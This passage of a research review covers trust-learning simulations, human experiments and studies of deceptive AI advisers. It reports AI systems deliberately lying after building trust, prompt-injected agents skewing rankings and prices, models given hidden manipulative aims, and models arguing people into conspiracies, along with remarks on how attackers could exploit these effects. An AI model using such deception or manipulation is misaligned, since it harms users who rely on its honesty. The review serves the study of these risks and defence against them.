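Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of several deceptive strategies, but the victims were always critical receivers. They compared types of receiver using only single runs, so their results don't show the average benefit of each added cue. They kept the random choices the same across these runs, so that the same agents talked and lied at the same moments. But the game is chaotic, and tiny numerical differences between computers made some runs visibly diverge after about 1,000 messages.

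In these runs, Red was honest 27% of the time, Cyan 80% and Black 97%. When all three were uncritical, Red's early boasts worked until it made two confessions to Cyan, who told Black. Black adopted Cyan's low opinion of Red after 150 messages. When all three were critical, this took 291 messages, because Black was also suspicious of Cyan's warning. The final estimates were about equally good in both runs. In a further run, Red was smart while the others stayed critical, and it lied more effectively because it understood what the others believed. Its lies kept Cyan's reputation from rising to its true level.

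Being critical protected agents better against crude propaganda. In a separate test, Red's only message was that it was almost perfectly honest, and it never blushed. Its audience was three honest agents whose initial trust in it was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A naive agent would have accepted the claim on first hearing, and uncritical agents quickly came to trust Red highly. Critical agents who started out doubtful or neutral at first lowered their trust in Red.

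After five rounds, however, their defence began to fail. Repeated outrageous claims had raised their reference scale, so the next one seemed less outrageous. Trust in Red rose, and it rose most in the agent that had started out most sceptical, because the same claim had surprised that agent most and so raised its scale furthest. The effect eventually wore off as the claim lost its novelty, and Red's reputation fell again.

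Letting the three victims talk honestly to each other helped two of them, who learned to trust each other and distrust Red. The initial sceptic and the other two came to distrust each other, and the sceptic accepted more of the propaganda than it had alone. When that agent was smart instead of critical, it wavered for a while, then recognised the propaganda and convinced the other two.

### How the deceptive strategies fared

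In the 100-run experiments, Red faced Cyan and Black, which were both critical agents. In the last four strategies in the table, Red is a smart receiver as well as a constant liar.

| Red's strategy | What Red does | Red's average reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Lies often, but sometimes tells the truth | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | Always lies | 0.4 |
| Clever | Always lies, using its better picture of what others believe | 0.4 |
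| Manipulative | Also flatters its listeners, preferring the least trusted | Highest of all |
| Dominant | Also praises itself, preferring the most trusted listeners | 0.4 |
| Destructive | Also attacks its enemies, preferring the most trusted listeners, and never blushes | 0.45 |

Red's reputation doubled when it always lied instead of being honest occasionally. Constant lying kept Red from admitting what it thought of itself, which listeners would have taken as a confession.

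Flattery worked best on average, while the results of self-praise varied more. In about half the runs with a dominant Red, the group's opinion of it settled before it could earn a high reputation. But a dominant Red was about ten times as likely as a merely clever one to be trusted above 0.95, and twice as likely as a manipulative one. The destructive Red rarely earned a very high reputation, but it often lowered the other two agents' reputations below its own.

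Honest agents lost reputation because the group was suspicious, even when Red used no special strategy. Black, who told the truth 97% of the time, had an average reputation of about 0.65, slightly below the 0.7 of the less honest Cyan. Black's reputation was usually either near 0.93 or near 0.33. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. An honest agent says what it thinks even when its opinion has drifted away from the group's, while a liar adjusts its message to each listener, so a listener that uses surprise to detect lies will often trust the liar more. With a dominant Red in the group, Black's reputation frequently fell below 0.05.

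A more calculating liar can also exploit the confession cue. In *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation* (2023), one agent tested each possible message on an approximate copy of its listener's mind, then sent the one it expected to give it the best reputation. Sometimes this meant describing itself as slightly less honest than the listener thought. The listener would take this for a confession, and the credit for honesty could outweigh the slightly worse self-description. The agent told the truth in about 14% of its conversations, yet the two ordinary agents thought it was honest about half the time. It did much better when its picture of the others' beliefs was accurate.

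### Revising trust compared with leaving it alone

All the agents in the reputation game revise their trust, so the game cannot show whether they would do better if they didn't. The simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, described earlier, allow that comparison. Isolated receivers who began with a trust of 0.66 gained almost nothing from belief-based updating, and they failed against sources that were wrong more often than right.

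That failure occurs because a source that is right 33% of the time about a true hypothesis produces the same mixture of reports as one that is right 67% of the time about a false hypothesis. A receiver with no other information cannot tell the two cases apart, however many reports it hears, so its conclusion depends on its initial trust. An initial trust of 0.34 would only reverse the problem, since the receiver would then recognize the liar but reject the honest source.

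Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated networks of 50 agents judging a single hypothesis, which was true. At each step, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a report from the outside world, and agents that had become confident sometimes shared their view with their neighbours. In some networks the agents revised their trust in sources, and in others trust stayed fixed at 0.66. Each network also had a set of "shadow" agents, which received the same outside reports but could not communicate with each other.

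When sources were right more than half the time, talking helped agents reach the truth faster, whether they revised their trust or kept it fixed. The agents that revised their trust were ahead at first, but those with fixed trust caught up, and clearly overtook them when outside reports were right 66% of the time. Some of the trust-revising groups had split into opposed camps, even though no agent had any motive to protect its opinions. Once an agent is sure of its answer, it may come to regard a neighbour who disagrees as less reliable than chance, and then count the disagreement as further support for that answer.

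The isolated agents with fixed trust learned slowly, but they could not fall into this trap. If the source is right more often than not, they must eventually reach the truth, and von Sydow and colleagues expect them to overtake the networks in the very long run.

### Spreading attention and warning people early

In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that doesn't require receivers to have better judgment. They put 50 agents in a version of the reputation game with one mass influencer, which never tells the truth and tries to convince the whole network that it is honest. Under one rule for choosing topics, agents prefer to talk about agents they already know. With the default settings, they are about nine times as likely to choose an agent who is twice as familiar, so propaganda about the influencer leads to more conversations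 about the influencer. Under the other rule, agents pick topics at random.

When agents stuck to familiar topics, an influencer at the centre of the network spread its propaganda effectively, and opinions became volatile and polarised. When they chose topics at random, its influence collapsed in every type of network, from a sparse ring to a densely connected group, and opinions settled broadly in line with reality. The agents tested credibility the same way under both rules, but the influencer could capture less of their attention when topics were random. Choosing topics at random might help less against an attacker who spreads falsehoods across many topics. Kainz and colleagues also leave open whether people would find the rule easy to follow.

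Another proposed defence is psychological inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) simulates citizens who hear from each other and from broadcasters. Citizens reject a message if they don't find its source credible or if they notice signs of manipulation, such as inflammatory language. They then update their beliefs, decide what to share and cut ties with peers who contradict them.

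Training makes a citizen more sensitive to signs of manipulation, but the benefit starts to fade after two rounds and is gone after six. In the simulations, training did much less once citizens had cut ties and formed echo chambers, where their beliefs hardened whether true or false. Training enough citizens before that point could also protect the untrained ones.

Inoculation did not necessarily make citizens reject truthful messages more often, but this result may also depend on timing. In the model, a broadcast carries more signs of manipulation the further it is from its audience's average belief, even when the broadcaster is honest. Once a biased broadcaster has misled the audience, an honest correction will therefore look more manipulative, and a newly trained citizen will be more likely to reject it.

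### What depends on the modelling choices

The Cassandra syndrome is due in large part to a simplification in the reputation game. Agents ignore the possibility that an honest speaker is misinformed, so a listener who disagrees with a speaker can only suspect it of lying. People can think a friend is mistaken without thinking she is a liar. An agent that could do the same would probably judge Black less harshly, but it would also let liars pass off their lies as mistakes.

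Enßlin and colleagues found that deceptive agents earned higher reputations when they told smaller lies than the published setting produces, so the averages in the table may understate what a careful liar could achieve. In groups of four or five agents, the gains from deception shrank, and the destructive strategy overtook the manipulative one on average. The researchers present their numbers as possible scenarios and have not tested most of their other assumptions, such as basing the reference scale on ten messages. With a longer memory, a propagandist would have to make more outrageous claims before they began to seem normal.

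Pilditch and colleagues took more of their settings from experiments on people. Those experiments typically found that inoculation improved performance by at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the model adds 0.3 to each trained citizen's sensitivity. But a standard deviation in a group of volunteers is a different unit from a step on the model's sensitivity scale, so the number of citizens who need training in the simulation is a poor guide to how many people would need it.

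## Experiments on how people learn which sources to trust

Psychologists have tested whether people revise their trust roughly as the Bayesian models describe. They usually invent the sources, so that participants start with no opinion of them and the researchers know exactly how reliable each one is.

### Four news stations

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American adults to imagine living on an alien planet with two kinds of policy, blue and green. In each round, the two were equally likely to be the better policy. A news station showed how a panel of five experts had voted, and participants moved a slider between "100% sure green" and "100% sure blue" before learning the right answer. Everyone spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. After each station's 28 rounds, participants completed six more without feedback, which covered every possible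 split of the votes.

Participants knew that stations might be uninformative or biased, but not which kinds they would encounter. The last two columns of the table give the probability, for a viewer who knows what kind of station is reporting, that blue is better.

| Station | Expert votes blue when blue is better | Expert votes blue when green is better | After a 3–2 vote for blue | After a 5–0 vote for blue |
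|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% | over 99% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% | under 1% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% | 95% |

The biased station is the hardest to interpret. Its experts back blue half the time even when green is better, and nearly always when blue is better, so a bare majority for blue suggests that green is better.

Participants learned to follow the helpful station and gave only slight weight to the random one. In the first seven rounds with the opposite station, their answers were no better than chance. By the last seven, they were going against its votes and were almost as accurate as with the helpful station.

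Participants had more trouble with bias. On average they treated a 3–2 vote for blue from the biased station as close to even, when they should have been 81% sure of green. A minority accounted for this modest adjustment, while most responded to the biased station much as they did to an unbiased one.

Schulz and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers to estimate their initial trust. On average, participants initially expected an expert to be right about 60% of the time. They then gained trust about as quickly as they lost it, contrary to the common view that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. If people treat real sources this way, an attacker loses no more trust by telling a lie than they gain by making a true claim. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the usual asymmetry may depend on dealing with other people, which their abstract stations did not involve.

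### When feedback is poor

In a second experiment, 111 other participants never learned the right answer. After each report, they saw the votes of an "Independent Council", another panel of five, and they knew that each member was right 75% of the time.

This time the opposite station misled people, and their answers were worse than chance for the first half of their 28 rounds with it. By the second half they had, on average, learned only to ignore it. They kept giving weight to the random station and did not measurably correct for the biased one. They also began with more trust, expecting an expert to be right about 68% of the time. Schulz and colleagues think people may rely more on their initial assumptions when learning is difficult.

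The council's votes contained enough information to do much better. An ideal learner that started with no assumptions about the stations performed nearly as well when it learned from the votes as when it learned from the right answers.

Based on these results, an attacker would do better to slant his reports than to lie every time. The biased panel's majority was right about 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the helpful panel, and nearly all its mistakes favoured blue. Across the two experiments, participants said they trusted the biased station less than the helpful one but much more than the random one. The review site's owner would be in the same position if he judged other companies' products fairly and praised his own regardless of quality. Someone who lies about everything can also benefit when feedback is poor, but in this experiment the benefit came from roughly the first fourteen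 reports.

Participants distinguished trust from usefulness. They gave the opposite station the lowest trust ratings of the four stations, but some rated it highly for improving their decisions.

### Liars with a known record

In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) tested whether people handle bad sources better when told how reliable each one is. In their main study, 204 participants each played 360 rounds, choosing between two slot machines ("bandits") in each round. One machine in each pair paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and participants had to work out which was which.

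Participants never saw whether they had won. Instead, one of three computerised agents reported the result. The three-star agent always told the truth, the two-star agent told it 75% of the time and the one-star agent 50% of the time. The researchers explained these figures and quizzed participants on them before the game. Bonuses depended on real wins, so participants gained nothing by believing a false report.

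An ideal learner would ignore the one-star agent, because that agent is just as likely to report a win after a loss as after a win. If the learner starts with no idea how often a machine pays, a first report from the two-star agent should shift the learner's estimate half as far as a first report from the three-star agent.

Participants gave more weight to more truthful agents. The two-star agent's reports had just under a third as much influence as the three-star agent's. The one-star agent's reports should have had no influence, but they had about a sixth as much as the three-star agent's. People were about five percentage points more likely to choose the same machine again after the one-star agent reported a win than after it reported a loss, which made their choices less accurate.

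One reason may be that the researchers said the agent lied half the time without explaining that this made its reports worthless. This is easy to miss because many of the reports were true. If a machine pays out 75% of the time, 75% of the wins the one-star agent reports on it are real, even though its reports give no information about how good the machine is.

In the researchers' other study, however, 104 people dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three, and the 50% agent had no detectable influence. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suspect that keeping track of three pairs left people with too little attention to filter out the noise. Known liars may therefore have the most influence on busy people, but none of these experiments varied the workload on its own.

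Participants also learned more from good news than from bad. The table shows how much each kind of report shifted the log-odds of choosing the machine again in the direction it implied.

| Agent | After a reported win | After a reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars (100% truthful) | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| Two stars (75%) | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| One star (50%) | 0.61 | −0.03 |

Neither of the small figures for reported losses can be distinguished from zero. When people knew an agent lied, they accepted its good news and disregarded its bad news, whereas the Bayesian models predicted slightly more learning from bad news. A habit of repeating the last choice could explain some of this pattern, though simulations of that habit reproduced only part of it. In the main study, the absolute gap between learning from good news and learning from bad news was about as large for the truthful agent as for the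 liars, and it was larger for the liars only relative to how much people learned from each agent. In the smaller study, it was larger for the liars on both measures.

The truthful agent's reports had more influence than the Bayesian models predicted, especially when the previous report on the same pair had come from a less truthful agent. Vidal-Perez and colleagues interpret this as a contrast effect, in which credible information carries more weight when the information around it is unreliable, and they suggest that public campaigns might use it. An attacker who controls one respected outlet might also use it by first flooding a topic with unreliable reports.

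Finally, participants gave extra weight to reports that were likely to be true, given how often the machine really paid. They couldn't see those odds, so they presumably judged a report partly by whether it fitted what they had already learned, which would be belief-based updating of the credibility of single messages.

### Judging a speaker by one claim

Collins and colleagues studied people who received no feedback. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, both before and after reading something he had said. In one version, the speaker was Michael, a clinical nurse specialist who recommended valium for a severe cough. In other versions, he recommended plenty to drink, or he was a drug addict.

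Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, expected claims again raised the rating by about half a point. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, too little to distinguish from no effect. The second group may have found the claims less odd. A comparable group from the same labour market rated the unexpected claims 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness before hearing who made them, compared with 2.96 in the original study.

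A third experiment, with 416 people, left out any mention of reliability. Participants read that they had overheard Michael telling somebody about the valium or the drinks, and that he later told them a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They found the medicine claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first claim was expected than when it was odd. Most of that difference seems to come from the odd claim lowering ratings. Compared with people who read no first claim, those who read an odd one gave ratings 0.56 points lower, although the analysis did not confirm this difference. Those who read an expected one gave ratings only 0.09 points higher.

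One sensible remark therefore barely raised participants' trust in the speaker, which suggests that a trust-building attack on people would need more than one. Participants lost trust in speakers who made odd claims even though they had no evidence that the claims were false, so honest speakers with surprising news would lose trust too.

Collins and colleagues also found that claims became less believable when an unreliable speaker endorsed them, by 0.72 points in one sample and 1.73 in another. Participants in the news-station experiments took many rounds to start treating the opposite station's reports as evidence for the reverse, but here a short description of the speaker was enough. Discrediting a true claim by having a distrusted source endorse it therefore seems practical. However, the descriptions conveyed more than unreliability, since a drug addict who recommends valium, for example,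 also has an obvious motive.

### An accusation and a denial

Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, tested whether political loyalty changes these judgments. They had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about Henry Light, an invented politician running for re-election. A prosecutor accused Light of taking a bribe, and a second prosecutor later said he had not taken one. Light belonged to the participant's own party or the other party, or his party was not stated.

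The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the denial returned it to its starting level, whichever party Light belonged to. Many earlier studies had found that people go on relying on information after someone has corrected it, but there was no sign of that here. The researchers also asked each participant how likely reliable and unreliable prosecutors were to make such an accusation if it was true and if it was false. Based on those estimates, the accusation should have raised participants' belief more than it did.

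Participants' trust in the accuser fell before anybody contradicted him. Compared with trust in prosecutors in general, it was 18 points lower when Light belonged to the participant's own party or had no stated party, and 10 points lower when Light belonged to the other party. Participants were therefore more lenient than in the neutral case towards someone who accused the other party, but no harsher towards someone who accused their own. This leniency may reflect partisanship, but prior beliefs could also explain it. Participants thought bribery more likely in a politician from the opposing party, so the accusation was less surprising, and a Bayesian receiver would also lose less trust in the accuser.

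Participants lost trust in the accuser but rated the second prosecutor the same as prosecutors in general, so attacking one member of an institution may not be enough to discredit the rest.

The participants had only one prosecutor's word against another's, and nothing in the story showed which was right. Sanna and colleagues present the result as good news about corrections, but the same pattern would let an attacker cancel the effect of a true accusation with a false denial, provided the denial came from somebody of equal standing.

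### Too trusting or too stubborn?

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. They do so unless something triggers suspicion, such as a visible motive or a researcher who asks whether the speaker is lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarises this idea, which he calls truth-default theory. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment, which real participants almost never suspect. Levine thinks that this default serves people well because most communication is honest.

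People still lean towards belief after a trigger. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that Bond and DePaulo's analysis of more than 200 studies found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, which means they accepted 53% of the lies. This gives a d′ of about 0.20, indicating very little discrimination, and a c of about −0.18, indicating a mild readiness to believe.

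By contrast, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at deciding whom to trust and that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail. In a review, Harkness (2020) sums up his argument that demagogues have mostly succeeded by repression or by taking up ideas their audiences already held. Mercier credits people with effective epistemic vigilance and thinks their usual mistake is to reject something true. A meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants supports him on this last point. It found that people judging information online rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones, according to *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*.

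The two bodies of evidence concern different situations. In a typical lie-detection study, a listener hears a stranger describe something the listener cannot check, and must judge by the stranger's manner alone. Online, people can compare a claim with what they know. Under the Bovens–Hartmann formula, a receiver with the same initial trust in a source can look credulous about one claim and stubborn about another. If it trusts a stranger at 0.6 (and sets *a* at one half), its belief in a claim it had thought as likely as not rises to 0.80, but its belief in a claim to which it had given a probability of 0.05 rises only to 0.17.

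The experiments on learning fit this picture better than they fit either theory alone. Participants in the news-station experiment had no reason to prefer blue or green, and they started out moderately trusting, as Levine would expect. But they were not in the truth-default state, because the researchers had warned them about bad stations and asked for a judgment every round. A graded expectation that an expert is right 60% or 68% of the time looks more like the educated guess that Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, use to explain people's bias towards belief. On that account, people who lack good cues assume honesty because most communication is honest. The experiment can't rule out a passive default among people who haven't been warned, which is the situation most attackers would prefer.

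Mercier's view better explains the results where claims conflict with what people already believe. Participants trusted speakers less after odd claims, and the prosecutor's accusation moved them less than their own estimates implied. His view has more trouble explaining why people still trusted the biased station a good deal while it misled them in one direction, and why the one-star agent influenced people who knew its record.

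Levine's theory also implies that motives matter more than demeanour, and some evidence supports this. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, most participants who received no background information judged all three statements about sexual harassment to be true. Those told of a possible motive to lie were more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality. An attacker who hides a motive and prepares a detailed story would therefore give people less reason to doubt it.

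How trusting people are in general seems to matter less than the situation. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes a large replication in which trusting people had a stronger tendency to believe but were no better at detecting lies. This contradicts an early idea that they might detect lies better because they have more experience of being deceived. Schulz and colleagues asked participants 50 questions about trust and media habits, and the answers did not predict how participants treated the news stations.

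### Sources that never change

None of these experiments tested a trust-building attack. Each news station kept the same reliability for all 28 rounds, so participants who had correctly learned that a station was helpful never had to notice a change. The slot-machine agents lied at random and had no stake in what participants chose. Michael made at most two claims.

Learning a station's quality well could be a handicap if that quality later changed. If the helpful station began voting like the opposite one after round 28, a receiver using the plain count would need about another 28 rounds before its estimate of the station's reliability fell below one half. People may notice a change sooner, since they forget old evidence, but Schulz and colleagues leave the question to future experiments in which a station's quality changes midway.

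Participants also got unusually good feedback. In the first news-station experiment, they learned the right answer within moments of every report, while somebody who buys a heater on a website's advice may wait years to learn whether it was safe. Even in the noisy version, participants got a second panel after every report and knew how accurate that panel was. Outside the laboratory, people would often have much less feedback, and an attacker could choose to lie about the things they were least likely to check.

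## Experiments on people advised by a deceptive AI system

*Learning to Lie*, by Musaffar and colleagues, reports the most direct test of a trust-building attack on people. Its AI adviser changed its behavior, unlike the invented news stations and slot-machine agents.

### An adviser that times its lies

Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in person in 25 teams of three. In each of the 25 rounds, a team picked a difficulty level and each player answered a question individually. The players then saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided influence points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had placed on whoever was right. Players learned the correct answer after every round, so they could base their trust on real outcomes.

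After ten rounds at 75% accuracy, the AI used one of two models of the players' trust to decide when to lie. One, from psychology, was a version of the Beta count with separate weights for how strongly players reacted to right and wrong answers, and different weights for people and for the AI. The other was a small neural network that the researchers trained on data from the game. It used the round number, who was right this time and how often each member had been right in the last five rounds to predict how the players would divide their points. Either model let the AI weigh the points a lie would attract now against the trust the AI would lose later. The AI always told the truth when all three players were right, and always lied when all three were wrong.

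The thirteen teams that faced the neural-network attacker scored worse in the last fifteen rounds than in the first ten (p < 0.01, so chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time). The twelve teams that faced the psychological attacker also scored lower on average, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). A test on twelve teams can miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the attack was harmless.

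The neural-network attacker did more damage than the psychological one (p < 0.05), but better forecasts may not be the whole reason, because the attackers also planned differently. The psychological attacker simulated the rest of the game and tried to maximise harm relative to a team with no AI. The neural-network attacker looked only five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score. The researchers' assessment of the psychological model also changed somewhat between versions of the paper. In a 2025 version, the model predicted the players' allocations less accurately than assuming equal shares did. In the 2026 abstract, Musaffar and colleagues write that it "does not lag too far behind" the network.

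Every team faced one of the two attackers, so the only baseline is each team's own first ten rounds. Anything else that changed later, such as tiredness, would look like an effect of the attack. Some of the damage was also unavoidable once the AI became less accurate, because a team that kept giving the AI a quarter of its points would have scored less even if the AI had lied at random. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a deceptive adviser harmed these teams, but weaker evidence that the timing of its lies was responsible.

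Under the neural-network attacker, players gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, but the researchers conclude that this loss of trust came too late, after significant harm. The teams also didn't learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. The AI tended to back the most accurate player's mistakes, which may have lowered the team's trust in that player. The players' abilities may also have been too similar to tell apart in 25 rounds.

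### The same games replayed with language models

Musaffar and colleagues then put language models in the players' position. Each model saw who had been right in earlier rounds, what the teammates had said to each other and which answers everyone had chosen, then divided the points. The researchers left out the questions because the models probably knew the answers. They could replay the adviser's lies unchanged because it had timed them using only the record of right and wrong answers, not the points it received.

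Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the human teams, while GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly worse. The attack lowered all four models' scores. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, lost the most. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error may grow through these steps, but they point out that these models had the highest scores before the attack. The score of a model that places its points well can fall further than that of one that spreads them evenly, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model easier to deceive. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

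GPT-4o mini did about as well with only the last three rounds of the record as with all of it. It did noticeably better when it could read the players' conversation, which must have contained hints about who was right that a list of past successes lacked. The attacker had also planned its lies around human trust, so one that predicted the language models' own allocations might have hurt them more.

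### Wrong answers with good reasons

The trivia adviser could only choose which answer to give, but language models usually give reasons too. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding reasons. They had 1,192 Americans rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI system gave its verdict. About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Within each group, about half saw only a verdict, and the others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model. Half the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end.

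A wrong verdict from the AI system, without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The system therefore lowered belief in true headlines much more than it raised belief in false ones, which would help an attacker who wants people to dismiss an honest report.

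Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotion may be the reason. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations more often confirmed what participants already thought, so participants had less reason to change their ratings.

The researchers checked the true-or-false labels themselves and got at least one trivia item wrong. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, as deceptive. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

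Participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist a tempting first answer, were no better protected. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's reasons would not have proved its verdict even if they were true. An attacker can get around this by checking that the verdict follows from the reasons.

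*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and measured trust directly. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, their average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, too small a gap to distinguish from chance.

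That comparison leaves out many cases where the attack failed, because participants who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge instead. Across all ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.38 and right ones 4.75. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, the gap was much larger, with wrong answers averaging 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
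|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard | 4.52 | 4.72 |

Participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions and on questions in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76 in biology and medicine). The most trusted wrong explanations generally sounded like an expert's, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Explanations that used flattery or expressed sympathy tended to be trusted less. The researchers had discarded the explanations that another language model rated least trustworthy. An attacker who skipped this step would probably be less successful, but the step is easy to copy.

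### Handing the job to an agent

Participants in these studies had little to do except judge the AI's answers, whereas people who hand a job to an AI agent are usually thinking about the job. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each complete three tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a tampered tool made the agent inflate the price of a competitor's tickets. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

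When participants saw only a general disclaimer at the start, the detection rate was 8.6%, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. More intrusive warnings raised both figures. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants, possibly because they concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent was honest.

Participants who had little trust in the agent's correctness during a task detected only 23.19% of attacks, but those with more trust detected even fewer (7.02%). Distrust may have made people look harder, but spotting a suspicious result would also make someone trust the agent less. Every task contained an attack, so nobody could raise a false alarm, and the experiment can't show whether the less trusting participants were better at telling attacks from normal behavior or just more willing to object.

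One student described checking the agent's first few results and trusting it from then on if they were right. A trust-building attack would work well against this habit, since the attacker only has to make the first few results correct. Participants who missed an attack often reported more trust in AI agents afterwards, as the counting model predicts for undiscovered lies.

### Persuasion that leaves no obvious trace

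When people ask for advice, there may be no single wrong answer for them to notice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or benign, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, counting changes in either direction.

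Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation and judging persuasion. The scores for manipulation, persuasion tactics and dishonesty barely correlated with how far beliefs moved. Their correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness did better, with a correlation of 0.14.

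Noise may explain some of this. People rarely put a slider in the same place twice, and nothing in a conversation could predict that part of the change. But language models given the conversation and the starting rating predicted the changes moderately well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the changes weren't all noise. Some of that success probably came from the starting rating, because someone who begins at 95 has little room to go up. The detection methods were also designed to find manipulative language, not to predict its effect. Still, a user who watches for flattery or pressure could easily miss the conversations that change their mind most.

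People may even think better of an AI after it has misled them. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale when they argued for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for it, and its conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

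Participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. The difference in trust was small, at 0.09 across all four experiments combined. According to one sentence in the paper's results, the models that argued against conspiracies had the advantage, which contradicts the abstract and the discussion. On either reading, arguing for a conspiracy did little to lower participants' trust in AI.

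GPT-4o was less persuasive when instructed to use only accurate claims, partly because it refused more often to promote the conspiracy. When it did comply, it kept 64% of its usual effect, apparently by choosing true facts that misleadingly supported the conspiracy. When the researchers corrected the false claims immediately, participants typically ended up believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start.

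### Whether initial distrust protected people

Before the exam questions, Fan and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI. The table covers about 98% of participants, leaving out the few who strongly trusted or strongly distrusted AI.

| Attitude to AI beforehand | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat distrustful | 4.42 | 3.86 | 0.56 |
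| Neutral | 4.64 | 4.34 | 0.30 |
| Somewhat trusting | 5.11 | 4.80 | 0.31 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people with high initial trust are among the most vulnerable. Somewhat trusting participants trusted wrong answers 0.94 points more than somewhat distrustful participants did, but they also trusted right answers 0.69 points more. Initial distrust mostly lowered trust in all answers, although the distrustful group distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

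The conspiracy experiments showed a similar pattern. Whichever side the AI took, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Distrust would therefore have protected them from a misleading AI, but they would also have learned less from an accurate one.

The evidence from compromised agents is mixed on whether people who start with less trust are more likely to detect attacks. When Li and colleagues divided participants into those with low and high initial trust, the two groups detected attacks at almost identical rates (8.21% and 8.33%). But the 85 people who noticed something had started with less trust than the 218 who did not, averaging 3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale. The first comparison may have shown almost no difference because dividing the scale into two groups discards information. Even so, a difference of 0.28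 points would be of little use for identifying who is at risk.

Danry and colleagues measured trust in the AI only after participants had rated the headlines. Participants who reported more trust had been more easily misled by verdicts given without explanations, and adding explanations did not detectably strengthen that relationship. But being persuaded could have made them report more trust, so this is weak evidence about the effect of initial trust.

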